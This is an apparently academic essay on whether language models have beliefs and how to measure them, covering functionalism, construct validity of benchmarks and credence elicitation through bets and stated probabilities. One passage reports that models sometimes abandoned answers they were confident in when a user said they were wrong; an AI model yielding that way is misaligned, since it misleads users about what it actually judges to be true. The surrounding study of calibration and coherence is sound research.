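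Cappelen and Dever deny that they are functionalists, although this might look like a functional definition. They treat behaviour as *evidence* of mental states and don't define those states by the role they play. Block's machine therefore doesn't worry them, because evidence can be strong without being conclusive. Finding Jones standing over a corpse with a knife is strong evidence that he is the killer, even though he could be innocent. A critic would have to identify something that mental states require and show that language models lack it.

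Cappelen and Dever also object to starting with a theory of understanding and then checking whether a model fits it. Biologists could identify frogs long before they had a theory of what makes something a frog, and people can tell whether Nora speaks Mandarin by having Mandarin speakers talk to her. This objection seems to apply more to ambitious theories than to Lewis's method, which starts with commonplaces. The connections Cappelen and Dever draw between answers, knowledge and goals are also commonplaces. Lewis would use them to define mental states, while Cappelen and Dever use them to infer that a model has those states.

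To defend the observation, Cappelen and Dever argue that people are excellent at detecting minds and, if pressed, would put our reliability at well over 99%. Most of us never mistake a refrigerator for something with beliefs. They think the early chatbot ELIZA fooled people only briefly, if at all. But in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games, some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human over a real person. They may have been guessing, but people seem to be much less reliable at judging chatbots than refrigerators. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees with Cappelen and Dever that traditional philosophy builds in human-centred assumptions, but holds that people's judgements about chatbots reflect such assumptions too.

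Other philosophers deny that Claude's sentence about Madrid is an answer, though it seems to be one. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that a system's words have meaning only if the system has the right kinds of intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have. On this view, a reader can still learn from the sentence what the capital of Spain is.

The connections between mental states are also less reliable in models than in people. The models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested often could not produce an example of a concept they had correctly defined, which weakens the inference from a good definition to an ability to use the concept. Cappelen and Dever rightly say that such failures don't show that a system has no mind, since children and adults make strange mistakes too. They also ask how we could find out what anyone knows if correct answers didn't indicate knowledge.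 That is a fair point about people, but each connection needs its own evidence before anyone relies on it for a language model. More of the connections may hold in newer models.

### Is the role too simple?

Room temperature causes a state in a thermostat that, together with the dial setting, turns the heating on. Critics say that if this is enough for a belief about the temperature and a desire for warmth, the functional account defines belief too broadly to be interesting.

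Some philosophers accept part of the conclusion. Lederman and Mahowald emphasise that interpretationism is compatible with very simple creatures having beliefs and desires, and Chalmers is willing to attribute generalised attitudes to a thermostat. An interpretationist can also reply that we can predict a thermostat's behaviour from its wiring diagram as easily as by treating it as an agent, whereas nobody can predict a coding model's next script by working through billions of numbers by hand.

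A better reply is to add to the theory that a belief can combine with many different goals and other beliefs, whereas the thermostat's state does only one thing. Someone who believes it will rain will take an umbrella if they want to stay dry, or leave the hose in the shed if they want to water the garden. If they also believe that rain delays the trains, they will leave earlier.

We can check the coding model for this flexibility by asking it for a script designed to fail on the user's computer, to test error handling. A model that believes the computer runs Windows might now write a command that only Linux recognises. If the same state helps produce Windows commands when the goal is a working script and Linux commands when the goal is a failing one, it does much more of what beliefs do than the thermostat's state does.

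There may be no sharp point at which a role becomes rich enough to count as belief. An insect that finds its way home but can't use what it knows for anything else would fall somewhere in the middle. Scientists can describe what its internal states do, and how flexibly, without deciding whether to call them beliefs.

### Is the role too human?

The opposite worry is that a complete theory of human belief would include things no machine could do. Fearful beliefs make people's hearts race, for example, and we learn many of our beliefs by seeing and touching things. If all of this were part of the role that defines belief, a language model would by definition have no beliefs.

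Chalmers considers a version of this objection in which what counts as belief depends on undiscovered details of human psychology. He replies that this would also exclude a Martian who argued, planned and learned as we do but had a different kind of brain. He doesn't think the ordinary word "belief" is so restrictive, but if it is, he suggests using a generalised notion that both people and machines could satisfy.

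Comparative psychologists have faced the same problem with animals. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) describes how they extended words like "cognition" from people to primates and birds, then to bees and octopuses, and more recently to bacteria and slime moulds. It interprets this practice as endorsing the idea that cognition can arise in systems with very different structures if their parts are suitably arranged. Some of these extensions are controversial, but few people now argue that lacking language prevents a crow from having beliefs.

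Lewis's rule requires only that most of the theory be true, so a system can lack some human features and still have beliefs. A racing heart seems easy to leave out, since a person whose heart never raced could still believe that a bear was nearby. It seems much harder to leave out the way beliefs combine with goals to produce action. Chalmers thinks this part is plausibly essential to belief, and that without it there would be little point in attributing beliefs.

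Stability is a harder case, because people usually keep a belief when someone rephrases a question about it, while a model may answer "Windows" to one wording and "Linux" to another. Chalmers points out that people are unreliable too. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every wording seems to have a false belief. He suggests that a model whose answer depends on the wording makes different judgements at different times and has no stable belief, like Schwitzgebel's in-between cases. The programmer could then say that the model took the computer to be running Windows when it wrote the script, but she would have no reason to expect it to assume the same when it writes the next one.

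## How can something be measured if no test defines it?

Researchers can use a functional definition to decide what to look for, but they still need a way to put a number on it. People who compare language models want to know how well each one reasons or how much it understands. Psychologists have long had the same problem with people. They can observe someone's answers or sweating palms, but they have to infer the person's reasoning ability or anxiety. They call an attribute that must be inferred in this way a construct.

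Letting a test define the construct is the quickest solution, but then nobody can ask whether the test is valid, which was Gillies's objection to operationalism. *Validity and Truth* (Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, 2003) explains the problem using classical test theory, in which a person's "true score" is roughly the average they would get if they could take the same test repeatedly. If intelligence is just the true score on an IQ test, that test measures intelligence perfectly. But every other test then measures its own construct perfectly too, and two different IQ tests measure two different things.

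### Checking a test against a network

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) offered psychologists an alternative. An employer who uses a block-moving test to choose workers only needs to know whether high scorers do the job well. A psychologist who wants to measure anxiety has no comparable standard to check scores against. Psychiatrists' ratings can also be wrong, and checking every standard against a better one would never end.

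Cronbach and Meehl therefore looked to theory for the meaning of a construct, as Carnap and Hempel had done for physics. A nomological network is a set of laws that connect constructs with one another and with things people can observe. The laws can be statistical, and at least some must involve observations. To validate a test, a researcher uses the network to predict how the test's scores will relate to other measurements, then checks those predictions.

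In one of their examples, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means two measurements rise together in perfect step, and 0 means they have no such relationship.) The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. If it measures anxiety, high scorers should also seem tense to people who know them, and they do (0.45). They should also think less efficiently after painful electric shocks, and they do (0.55). If it measures ambition, scores should be related to social class and career aims, but they are not. Anxiety is therefore the better interpretation, although no single result defines it.

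A test can eventually correct the judgments that first led people to trust it. People originally judged temperature by touch, and they trusted mercury as a measure because it expanded when things felt hotter. Mercury then gave more consistent results than touch, and physicists worked out why it expands, so people no longer check thermometers by hand.

The drawback is that a construct is only as definite as its network. Cronbach and Meehl accepted that psychologists could say what anxiety is only "when we know all of the laws involving it". If one researcher's network for aggressiveness includes hidden hostility and another's includes only open attacks, the same evidence can validate a test for the first researcher and count against it for the second.

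### A small network for reasoning

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, applies this account to language models. His main example is reasoning, and he takes its network from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. That theory has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and a general factor at the top. A small part of the network might be:

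- Reasoning helps with continuing number sequences, solving logic puzzles and planning.
- Good reasoners tend to have good working memory, which is the ability to hold information in mind while using it.
- Reasoning has little to do with emotional intelligence.

Suppose a theory predicts that reasoning correlates highly with working memory but only weakly with emotional intelligence, and a researcher tests 200 language models on all three. If the correlations are 0.62 and 0.05, the reasoning test passes both checks. Psychologists call the first check convergent and the second discriminant. The discriminant check is important because a test that correlates highly with everything may be measuring something more general, such as how well a model follows instructions.

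Now suppose the correlation with emotional intelligence is 0.70. Cronbach and Meehl list three places where the fault could lie:

- **The test.** Both tests might demand answers in a strict format, so that both scores partly measure formatting. The researcher could let the models answer freely and test them again.
- **The network.** Reasoning and emotional intelligence might really go together in language models. The researcher would then have to change the network, which also changes what "reasoning" means.
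- **The experiment.** The 200 models might include tiny ones that fail everything and huge ones that pass everything, which would make almost any two tests correlate. The researcher could compare models of similar size.

The correlation alone doesn't show which of these is right. Cronbach and Meehl require the researcher to test any change on new data, since anyone can adjust a theory to fit results they already have. Freiesleben would usually suspect the test first, because AI researchers have little experience validating benchmarks. That seems sensible for now, but a researcher who always blamed the test would never discover that the theoretical network was wrong.

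The potemkin results, in which models defined concepts correctly but often could not use them, are a failed prediction of this kind.

### Justified uses and real causes

Samuel Messick, and later Michael Kane, developed an inferential account of validity, in which validity depends on whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation or use of a score. Suppose a company chooses a model to fill in tax forms because it scored well on a reasoning benchmark. On this account, the company needs evidence that high scorers fill in forms accurately, and should also consider what happens when they make mistakes. The same score might justify using the model to explain tax rules to students but not to file anyone's return.

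In *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom and colleagues object that calling the interpretation "IQ scores measure intelligence" valid adds nothing to calling it true. They are right about that sentence, but a decision to let a model file tax returns isn't true or false, and the inferential account is more useful there.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a causal account, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer meets both conditions, because water has a temperature and hotter water makes the mercury expand further. For a reasoning benchmark to be valid, some models would have to score higher *because* they reason better. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want researchers to study how an attribute produces the scores rather than how it relates to other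 attributes.

Model size shows why someone might want this stricter account. Larger models tend to do better on many tests, so size could correlate with reasoning and working memory about as well as a real reasoning test does. But size doesn't measure reasoning, because if further training improved a model's reasoning, its size would stay the same.

### Why Freiesleben prefers the network

Freiesleben thinks the causal account is too demanding. Researchers have found internal mechanisms for narrow things such as the location of Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge and addition, but he sees no convincing evidence of one for reasoning, which is much broader. A defender of the causal account could conclude that benchmarks don't measure reasoning in models at all. Freiesleben considers this too restrictive, because words like "reasoning" help people describe and predict what models do. The defender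 could instead say that a model's reasoning ability is just its behaviour. But a model's behaviour on one test doesn't cause its behaviour on another, so only correlations between tests would remain, and the network account already describes those.

Freiesleben objects that the inferential account says too little about what a test measures. Kane himself accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs typically depend on a network. Freiesleben thinks the network account is especially useful while people still disagree about what "reasoning" means for a model. He thinks the inferential account could add more once legal and ethical questions about scores become pressing.

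His case is weaker against the causal account than against the inferential one. If nobody has shown that a reasoning ability inside the model causes its scores, Borsboom can say that nobody has yet shown the benchmark to be valid. The missing evidence is a reason to look for the cause or make a more modest claim, but it doesn't show that a benchmark can be valid without such a cause.

### Meaning without reference

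Borsboom mainly objects that the network account gives a word meaning without ensuring that the word refers to anything. He also doubts that psychologists' networks are detailed enough to pick out a single attribute. Freiesleben replies to this second point that the networks could be much richer for AI, because it is easy to run dozens of benchmarks on the same model but hard to get the same people to take dozens of tests.

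The first point is true, but it isn't a fault in a theory of meaning, since a word like "caloric" can have a meaning even though it refers to nothing. The objection is much stronger against anyone who treats a successful network as proof that a model has the ability.

Freiesleben argues that an underlying cause, if one exists, should produce the correlations, so finding them is at least necessary to show that the cause exists. Even if there is no such cause, he thinks the correlations partly justify describing models in words from human psychology. The example of model size suggests that this justification can be very weak, because a correlation can have an explanation unrelated to what those words mean.

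*Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* goes further and calls the view that theories are nomological networks "outmoded". It recommends judging theories by how well they explain the evidence. A researcher following this advice would ask why reasoning and working memory scores rise together, and whether a shared ability explains this better than alternatives such as model size.

Lewis's method of definition suggests a similar repair. If the network specifies what causes reasoning and what reasoning causes, then "reasoning" refers to whatever state has those causes and effects, if any does. Whether there is a real cause, as Borsboom requires, is then a separate question that experiments can investigate.

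### What benchmark designers do

Many AI researchers skip most of this work. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed benchmarks from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts then chose 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

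| What the 445 articles did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark was meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measured it | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others for something similar | 35.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% covered concepts whose meaning is disputed, such as "harmlessness", so only about four in ten benchmarks came with a widely accepted definition. The 53.4% is also generous, because it includes articles that only pointed out that their tasks came from real work. Other reviewers might have judged some articles differently. When two experts reviewed the same article, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released but didn't publish at these conferences.

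GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, shows how test scores can be hard to interpret. Its creators presented it as useful for probing "informal reasoning", but a model also needs to read the question and do the arithmetic, so a wrong answer could come from a failure in any of the three. Models also do worse on new questions of the same kind, which suggests that some models had seen the originals in training. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school maths, but that its connection to logical reasoning needs more explanation.

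Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to test measures against a network of theoretical relations, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

### Estimating abilities from 4,395 models

Kearns (2025) tries to quantify construct validity in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. The data are the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 multiple-choice tasks, which include detecting sarcasm, reading tables and keeping track of shuffled objects.

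Some pairs of tasks correlate as we would expect in a network. Scores on two tasks that involve recalling details from lists correlate at 0.93, while the correlation between scores on questions about sport and on a logic puzzle about liars is only 0.11. But the average correlation is 0.64, so models that do well on one task tend to do well on most of the others.

Psychologists often analyse such scores with a latent factor model:

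x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's scores, and f is the model's level on each of a few latent variables, or factors, which stand for abilities that nobody observes directly. L is how strongly each task depends on each factor, and e is the error particular to each task, from causes such as confusing wording. A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores.

When Kearns did this, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. It looked like a general ability, but it also rose with the size of the AI model. Kearns therefore built a "structured capabilities model". Unlike the standard one, it lets size influence the factors and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve, since they can't go far below guessing or above 100%.

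| Version | Allows for size | S-shaped curve | Largest factors' shares of the common variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | No | 72%, 16% |
| Curve only | No | Yes | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Structured capabilities | Yes | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Kearns interprets the three factors in the last row as abilities. The first is strongest in simple counting and parsing, the second in tasks such as detecting sarcasm and judging causes, and the third in problems that require keeping track of several steps. The third appears mostly in the largest models.

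Kearns concludes that the general factor was a stand-in for size, and that allowing for size reveals more meaningful abilities. The table suggests a different explanation. The large factor had already split into three when Kearns added the curve, and adding size barely changed the result. Size also explained only about 47% of the variation in the original factor. After Kearns adjusted the scores for size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so the models still had something in common besides size.

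Kearns also tested whether the factors could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. The structured model had a lower average error than a rival method that doesn't account for errors specific to one task (1.16 against 1.47), and it did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant. The method is useful for comparing explanations of benchmark scores, but these results don't establish that the three factors are real abilities. Kearns interpreted the factors after seeing which tasks grouped together, while Cronbach and Meehl would want a network that predicted the grouping in advance.

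### Networks built for people

One attempt to make such a prediction has failed. Kearns describes a 2024 study in which Ilić and Gignac sorted benchmark tasks by the human abilities in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory and tested the arrangement on 591 language models, but could not get it to fit the scores acceptably. A simpler arrangement did fit. It had a single factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge, and a general factor that influenced every task.

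The failure doesn't prove that models lack the human pattern of abilities, since the benchmarks may have measured those abilities badly. The sample also differs from a sample of people, because companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and the available models change quickly. Even a good fit would mainly describe how models differ from one another. Reasoning and memory scores could rise together across 591 models without any one model using its memory to reason.

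Freiesleben expects that the network for models may eventually differ from the human network, but still recommends starting with the human one. When people hear that a model can reason, they assume it has the abilities that go with reasoning in people, and a test based on the human network checks some of those assumptions.

This is a good reason to start there, but it makes later changes awkward. Cronbach and Meehl point out that changing a network to fit new observations in effect redefines the construct. Suppose researchers find that reasoning and working memory are unrelated in language models and remove the connection. Their benchmark may then fit the new network, but a lawyer who reads that a model is excellent at reasoning will still expect it to keep track of a long argument. The researchers could keep the word "reasoning" if they told her that this expectation no longer holds.

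## Can degrees of belief be measured from answers and choices?

Credence, or degree of belief, has the most developed operational definition of any mental state. In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's credence in rain as the price at which she would be willing to either buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. If her price is 40p, her credence is 0.4. Like Bridgman, de Finetti wanted every concept to come with a way of measuring it.

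The definition also gives a reason for credences to follow the rules of probability. Suppose she would pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and 60p for one that pays £1 if it stays dry. The pair would cost her £1.20, but exactly one ticket would pay out, so she would lose 20p whatever the weather.

### What one bet reveals

Suppose a bet gains 2 points if an event happens and loses 1 point if it does not. A person with credence p in the event should expect to gain 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, which is positive when p is above 1/3. Someone who cares only about her average score will accept the bet if her credence is above 1/3 and refuse it if her credence is lower. Bets at other odds narrow the range. If a bet gains 4 points or loses 1, the threshold is 1/5, so if she accepts that bet but refuses the original one, her credence is between 1/5 and 1/3.

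These thresholds are wrong for anyone who is averse to risk. Say each point is worth £100 and Maria has only £100 to last the week. Losing it might be as bad for her as gaining £200 would be good. If we score the win as 2 and the loss as −2, the bet is worth 2p − 2(1 − p) to her, which is positive only when her credence p is above 1/2. With a credence of 0.45 she would refuse, and by the definition we would wrongly conclude that her credence is below 1/3.

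Frank Ramsey had described this problem in a 1926 paper. He thought betting was a basically sound way to measure belief, but inexact because extra money matters less to people who have plenty, some people enjoy or dislike gambling, and the offer of a bet may change what a person thinks. For example, someone who would win a fortune by falling asleep before midnight has a new reason to doubt that she will.

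Ramsey's solution was to measure values first. He would look for something Maria doesn't care about in itself, such as whether a coin lands heads, and check that she doesn't mind which side wins her the better prize. Her credence in heads must then be 1/2. If she is also indifferent between keeping her £100 and tossing the coin to gain £200 or lose £100, the gain and the loss matter equally to her. From this, an experimenter can work out that her threshold for the original bet is 1/2.

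The statistician Leonard Savage generalised this approach in 1954. He proved that if a person's preferences satisfy certain conditions, there is exactly one set of credences, and essentially one scale of values, on which she always prefers the option with the highest expected value. One condition is that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Savage's method derives beliefs and values from the same choices, much as Lewis's method defines belief and desire together.

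### Beliefs without preferences

In 2007 the philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argued that a person could have credences without having any preferences. They imagined a Zen monk who has opinions about the world but is indifferent to every outcome. He would not choose one bet over another, so if credences are defined by choices, he has none. A defender of this definition could answer that his credences are defined by the bets he would make if he wanted money. But a monk who wanted money might also have different opinions.

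Eriksson and Hájek concluded that "degree of belief" should be a basic concept in the theory of rational belief and decision, and should not be defined in terms of bets or preferences. On this view, choices are evidence about degrees of belief, as they would be on the theoretical account.

In 2000, Lyle Zynda raised a different problem for Savage's method. Suppose we describe the strength of a belief by the number b = 9p + 1, where p is the person's credence, so that b runs from 1 to 10. Someone with a credence of 0.4 has a b of 4.6. We can also give her a decision rule adjusted to the new numbers, by which she accepts the original bet whenever b is above 4 and makes exactly the same choices as before. Yet her b-values for rain and no rain add up to 11, while certainty is only 10, so they don't behave like probabilities. Her choices therefore can't show that the strengths of her beliefs are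 probabilities.

It seems that b is just p in other units, as Fahrenheit is Celsius in other units. If so, choices alone do not fix the units. People use the probability scale because it makes decision theory simpler, which is a theoretical reason.

### Why paying a language model doesn't help

Economists often pay people to report their credences accurately. A common scheme deducts the squared difference between the report and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. People who want to keep as much money as possible on average should then report their true credence. For example, someone with a credence of 0.4 loses 0.24 on average by reporting 0.4, and 0.28 by reporting 0.6.

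The scheme depends on knowing what people want. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers can usually assume that people prefer more money, but that it is hard to justify a similar assumption about a language model or to make a payment credible to it. A promise of points is only more text in the prompt. A model that refuses the bet might have a low credence, might be imitating the caution of human writers, or might have failed to follow the instruction to maximise its points.

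Bets with pretend money are hard to interpret as measures of belief. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) suggests using stakes in a fake prediction market as a numerical signal of a model's confidence. But *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), which had four AI agents bet on the tournament, reports that the correlation between stake and stated confidence depended heavily on the agent. It was 0.85 for Grok and −0.20 for Claude. Claude bet more on unlikely results that it thought the bookmaker had underrated, so its larger stakes didn't indicate higher confidence that those results would happen. Betting this way can be rational, since a team with a 30% chance of winning is a good bet at odds that imply 20%.

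Threatening a model with penalties doesn't solve the problem either. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models could often state their uncertainty accurately but acted as if mistakes hardly mattered, even when the penalties were severe.

A person who has just stated a probability may adjust her next choice to match it. With a language model, researchers can avoid this by asking each question in a new conversation, where the model has no record of its other answers. They can also repeat the question as often as they like.

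### Keeling and Street's three claims

Researchers who attribute degrees of belief to language models rarely use bets. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) examine what these researchers mean and whether their methods work, and defend three claims.

Their semantic claim is that researchers generally mean such attributions literally. Researchers might seem to be talking only about the probability of the next word, but they attribute credences about films and history as well. Nor do they just want a useful number. Many say they want honest models, and they warn that a model could imitate a well-calibrated person without reporting its own confidence. (A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the things she calls 80% likely happen 80% of the time.)

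Their metaphysical claim is that language models plausibly have credences, or degrees of confidence, but that the evidence is inconclusive. For example, a model can move through a simulated space by typing commands and then describe the layout. Credences about the space might explain this ability, but so might statistical patterns in language.

Their epistemic claim is that even if models have credences, current techniques may not track them. Keeling and Street discuss three techniques, using the example of whether David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*:

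- **Asking the model how confident it is.** The program picks each word partly at random, so a model that answers "75%" might have answered "90%".
- **Asking the same question many times and counting the answers.** The count depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how predictable the text is. If "Yes" has a probability of 75% and "No" has 25% at a temperature of 1, "Yes" has 90% at a temperature of 0.5 and about 63% at a temperature of 2.
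- **Reading off the probability of the word "Yes".** The model could also agree by writing "sure" or "absolutely", so a researcher might add up all the words that mean yes. But it is unclear how to combine a 70% chance of "Yes" with a 12% chance of "probably", and the numbers change when someone rewords the question.

Keeling and Street suggest that a temperature of 1 avoids distortion, because developers typically use it in training. But they see no reason why the frequency of an answer should match a credence. A person who is 75% sure that Fincher directed the film will probably say "Fincher" every time they are asked.

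The randomness of a single answer seems a less serious problem. A kitchen scale whose readings vary still measures weight, as long as the flour's weight determines where the readings cluster. It is harder to tell whether a model's different answers have a common source.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested for a common source in a study they published in September 2026. They don't identify a credence with any single answer. They assume that for each case a model has a degree of belief z, a latent variable between 0 and 1, and that every answer reflects z imperfectly. For a yes-or-no decision, they assume that

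logit Pr(yes) = α + β × logit(z)

where logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x). The number β, which has to be positive, controls how sharply the decision depends on the belief. Together α and β set the threshold, which is the value of z at which the model is equally likely to choose yes or no. For the bet that gains 2 and loses 1, a model that followed the payoffs would have a threshold of 1/3. The equation then gives these chances of accepting:

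| Degree of belief z | Chance of accepting if β = 1 | Chance of accepting if β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33% | 6% |
| 0.4 | 57% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 94% |
| 0.7 | 82% | over 99% |

When the model states a probability as a number, Smolin and Wilder assume that its stated numbers vary but equal z on average. They also assume that the answers are independent of one another once z is fixed, so z has to account for any correlation between them.

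They used 500 cases from each of three domains. In the first, the model read a profile of a patient from a US health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify the werewolves among them, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

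For each case they collected 16 outputs. Three were reports of probability: a number, a choice among five ranges, and a choice among five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were decisions. One was a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 presented four thresholds in three framings. For a threshold of 1/3, the model received these instructions in separate prompts:

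- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if not.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a sick patient costs twice as much as screening a healthy one.

All three call for the same decision from someone who cares only about the average result. The other thresholds were 20%, 10% and 5%.

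Smolin and Wilder tested nine models: Gemma 3 in three sizes, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. They estimated α, β and the other fixed numbers from one set of cases. For each new case, they inferred z from the model's three reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the reports.

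For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. Their chance of choosing yes rose slowly and unevenly with z, as in the β = 1 column, while stronger models came closer to switching from no to yes at a threshold.

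In harder tests, Smolin and Wilder estimated the link between belief and decision from two framings and predicted decisions in the third. They then did the same with domains, and finally changed both framing and domain at once. For these tests, they used a single α and β for all prompts instead of a separate pair for each, and took the threshold from the instructions. Predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models but became considerably worse for weaker ones.

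They also found that, for the best models, inferring z from a single stated probability gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive accuracy they got by inferring z from all the other answers. A single report therefore seems to be a fairly good measurement for these models and tasks, although Keeling and Street are right that any one report might have come out differently.

The weakest models responded differently to framings that should have been equivalent, and often accepted a bet only at a higher z. Smolin and Wilder mention that risk aversion could explain this, the difficulty Maria raised for the betting definition. Their method can allow for it because it estimates each threshold from the model's behaviour. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models also have degrees of belief, but do not necessarily hold them as probabilities, which is close to the possibility Zynda described.

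### What would have counted against belief

The experiment could have failed in several ways. A model's reports might have carried no information about its decisions. The link between belief and decision might have differed with every framing, so that an observer had to learn each one separately. Two latent numbers might have predicted the answers much better than one, which would suggest that the answers depended on more than a judgment of likelihood. Smolin and Wilder tested two numbers on every model and domain, and they predicted the answers no better than one.

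These results would mean little without the restrictions on how z affects the answers. A single number can encode any set of answers if the rule for reading it is flexible enough. For example, the digits of 0.1011010011010 could record 13 decisions in order, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Every pattern of decisions would then match some value of z, just as a careless Ramsey sentence is true of almost any system. Smolin and Wilder rule this out by requiring that a higher z always makes a yes more likely. This restriction also makes it reasonable to interpret z as a degree of belief, since someone who becomes more confident that a patient is ill should not become less willing to screen them.

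### A model or a conversation

Smolin and Wilder also examined whether a belief belongs to a model or to one conversation with it. They first had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases in each domain, without asking for a probability. For each case, they kept five separate pieces of reasoning, then continued each one five times and asked for a probability.

About half the variation in the model's answers to a given case came from which piece of reasoning it started with. When that reasoning led it to suspect a player, it still suspected that player in most continuations, but it might not have if it had started with different reasoning. In a related test with 20 pieces of reasoning per case, answers predicted decisions better when both followed the same reasoning, though they still had some predictive value when the reasoning differed.

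An observer can use answers from any conversation to predict what a model will do in general, but to learn why it voted against a particular player, the observer should ask in the conversation where it cast that vote.

### Evidence of incoherence

Yamin and colleagues found that models' choices are inconsistent with the probabilities they state. They asked whether a model's decisions contain information about the outcome that its stated probability does not. Suppose a model gives each patient in a group a 30% chance of heart disease. If the patients it then diagnoses turn out to be ill more often than those it doesn't, its decisions contain information that its stated probability left out.

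They tested four models on four medical tasks, and all 16 combinations failed. The failure was largest for Llama 4 Scout, where adding the decision to the stated probability improved predictions of who was ill by about 15% on average, compared with 5% to 6% for DeepSeek R1 and two versions of GPT-5. They also tested whether decisions move in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. Nine combinations clearly passed, one clearly failed and the other six were compatible with a weaker version of the requirement.

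Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found larger mismatches between models' confidence and their actions. They asked seven models about future events and then had them bet on a prediction market. Each model chose the side favoured by its stated confidence at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often chose the other side in a majority of cases. Models that could search for answers to trivia questions did so only somewhat more often when they were unsure. When a user said an answer was wrong, models sometimes abandoned answers they were confident in and defended ones they weren't.

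Other studies compare models' probabilities with the rules of probability. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models often broke these rules, in ways that resembled human errors. Bayes' theorem is the rule for changing a credence in response to evidence. Suppose 20% of patients have a disease, and a test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 20% of those who don't. After a positive result, the probability of disease should be 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.16), or 50%.

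Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured how far models depart from this rule. Some ways of having a model take in evidence gave nearly Bayesian results, while others seemed to rely on a learned shortcut. The shortcuts often did better on the task, which the researchers take to mean that the models' assumptions about the world were wrong. In the example, if the test is really positive for only 5% of healthy patients, the correct answer is 80%. A model that believed the 20% figure but answered 75% would break Bayes' theorem and be closer to the correct answer.

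### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they tested different models. Pal and colleagues tested small open models along with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, while the most coherent models in Smolin and Wilder's study were newer and more capable. Smolin and Wilder's weakest models were also incoherent. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) likewise found that larger and more capable models follow Bayes' theorem more closely. But capability can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models in Pal and colleagues' tests.

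The methods differ even more. Pal and colleagues compared each bet with the best bet for someone who held the stated confidence. Smolin and Wilder's main analysis let each decision have its own threshold. Suppose a model accepted a bet that gains 2 or loses 1 only when the chance of winning was at least 50%. It would look coherent in Smolin and Wilder's analysis, because its decisions would still depend on z in a regular way, but Pal and colleagues would count some of its refusals as mistakes.

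In Pal and colleagues' betting experiment, the models may also have received new evidence between stating a belief and betting. The example prompt for stating a belief leaves out the market's odds, while the betting prompt includes them. A model that gives an event an 80% chance and then learns that the market gives it 30% might reasonably lower its estimate to 25% and bet against the event. The bet would contradict its earlier answer but not its current belief. This explanation doesn't cover the trivia questions, where the model learned only that it could search.

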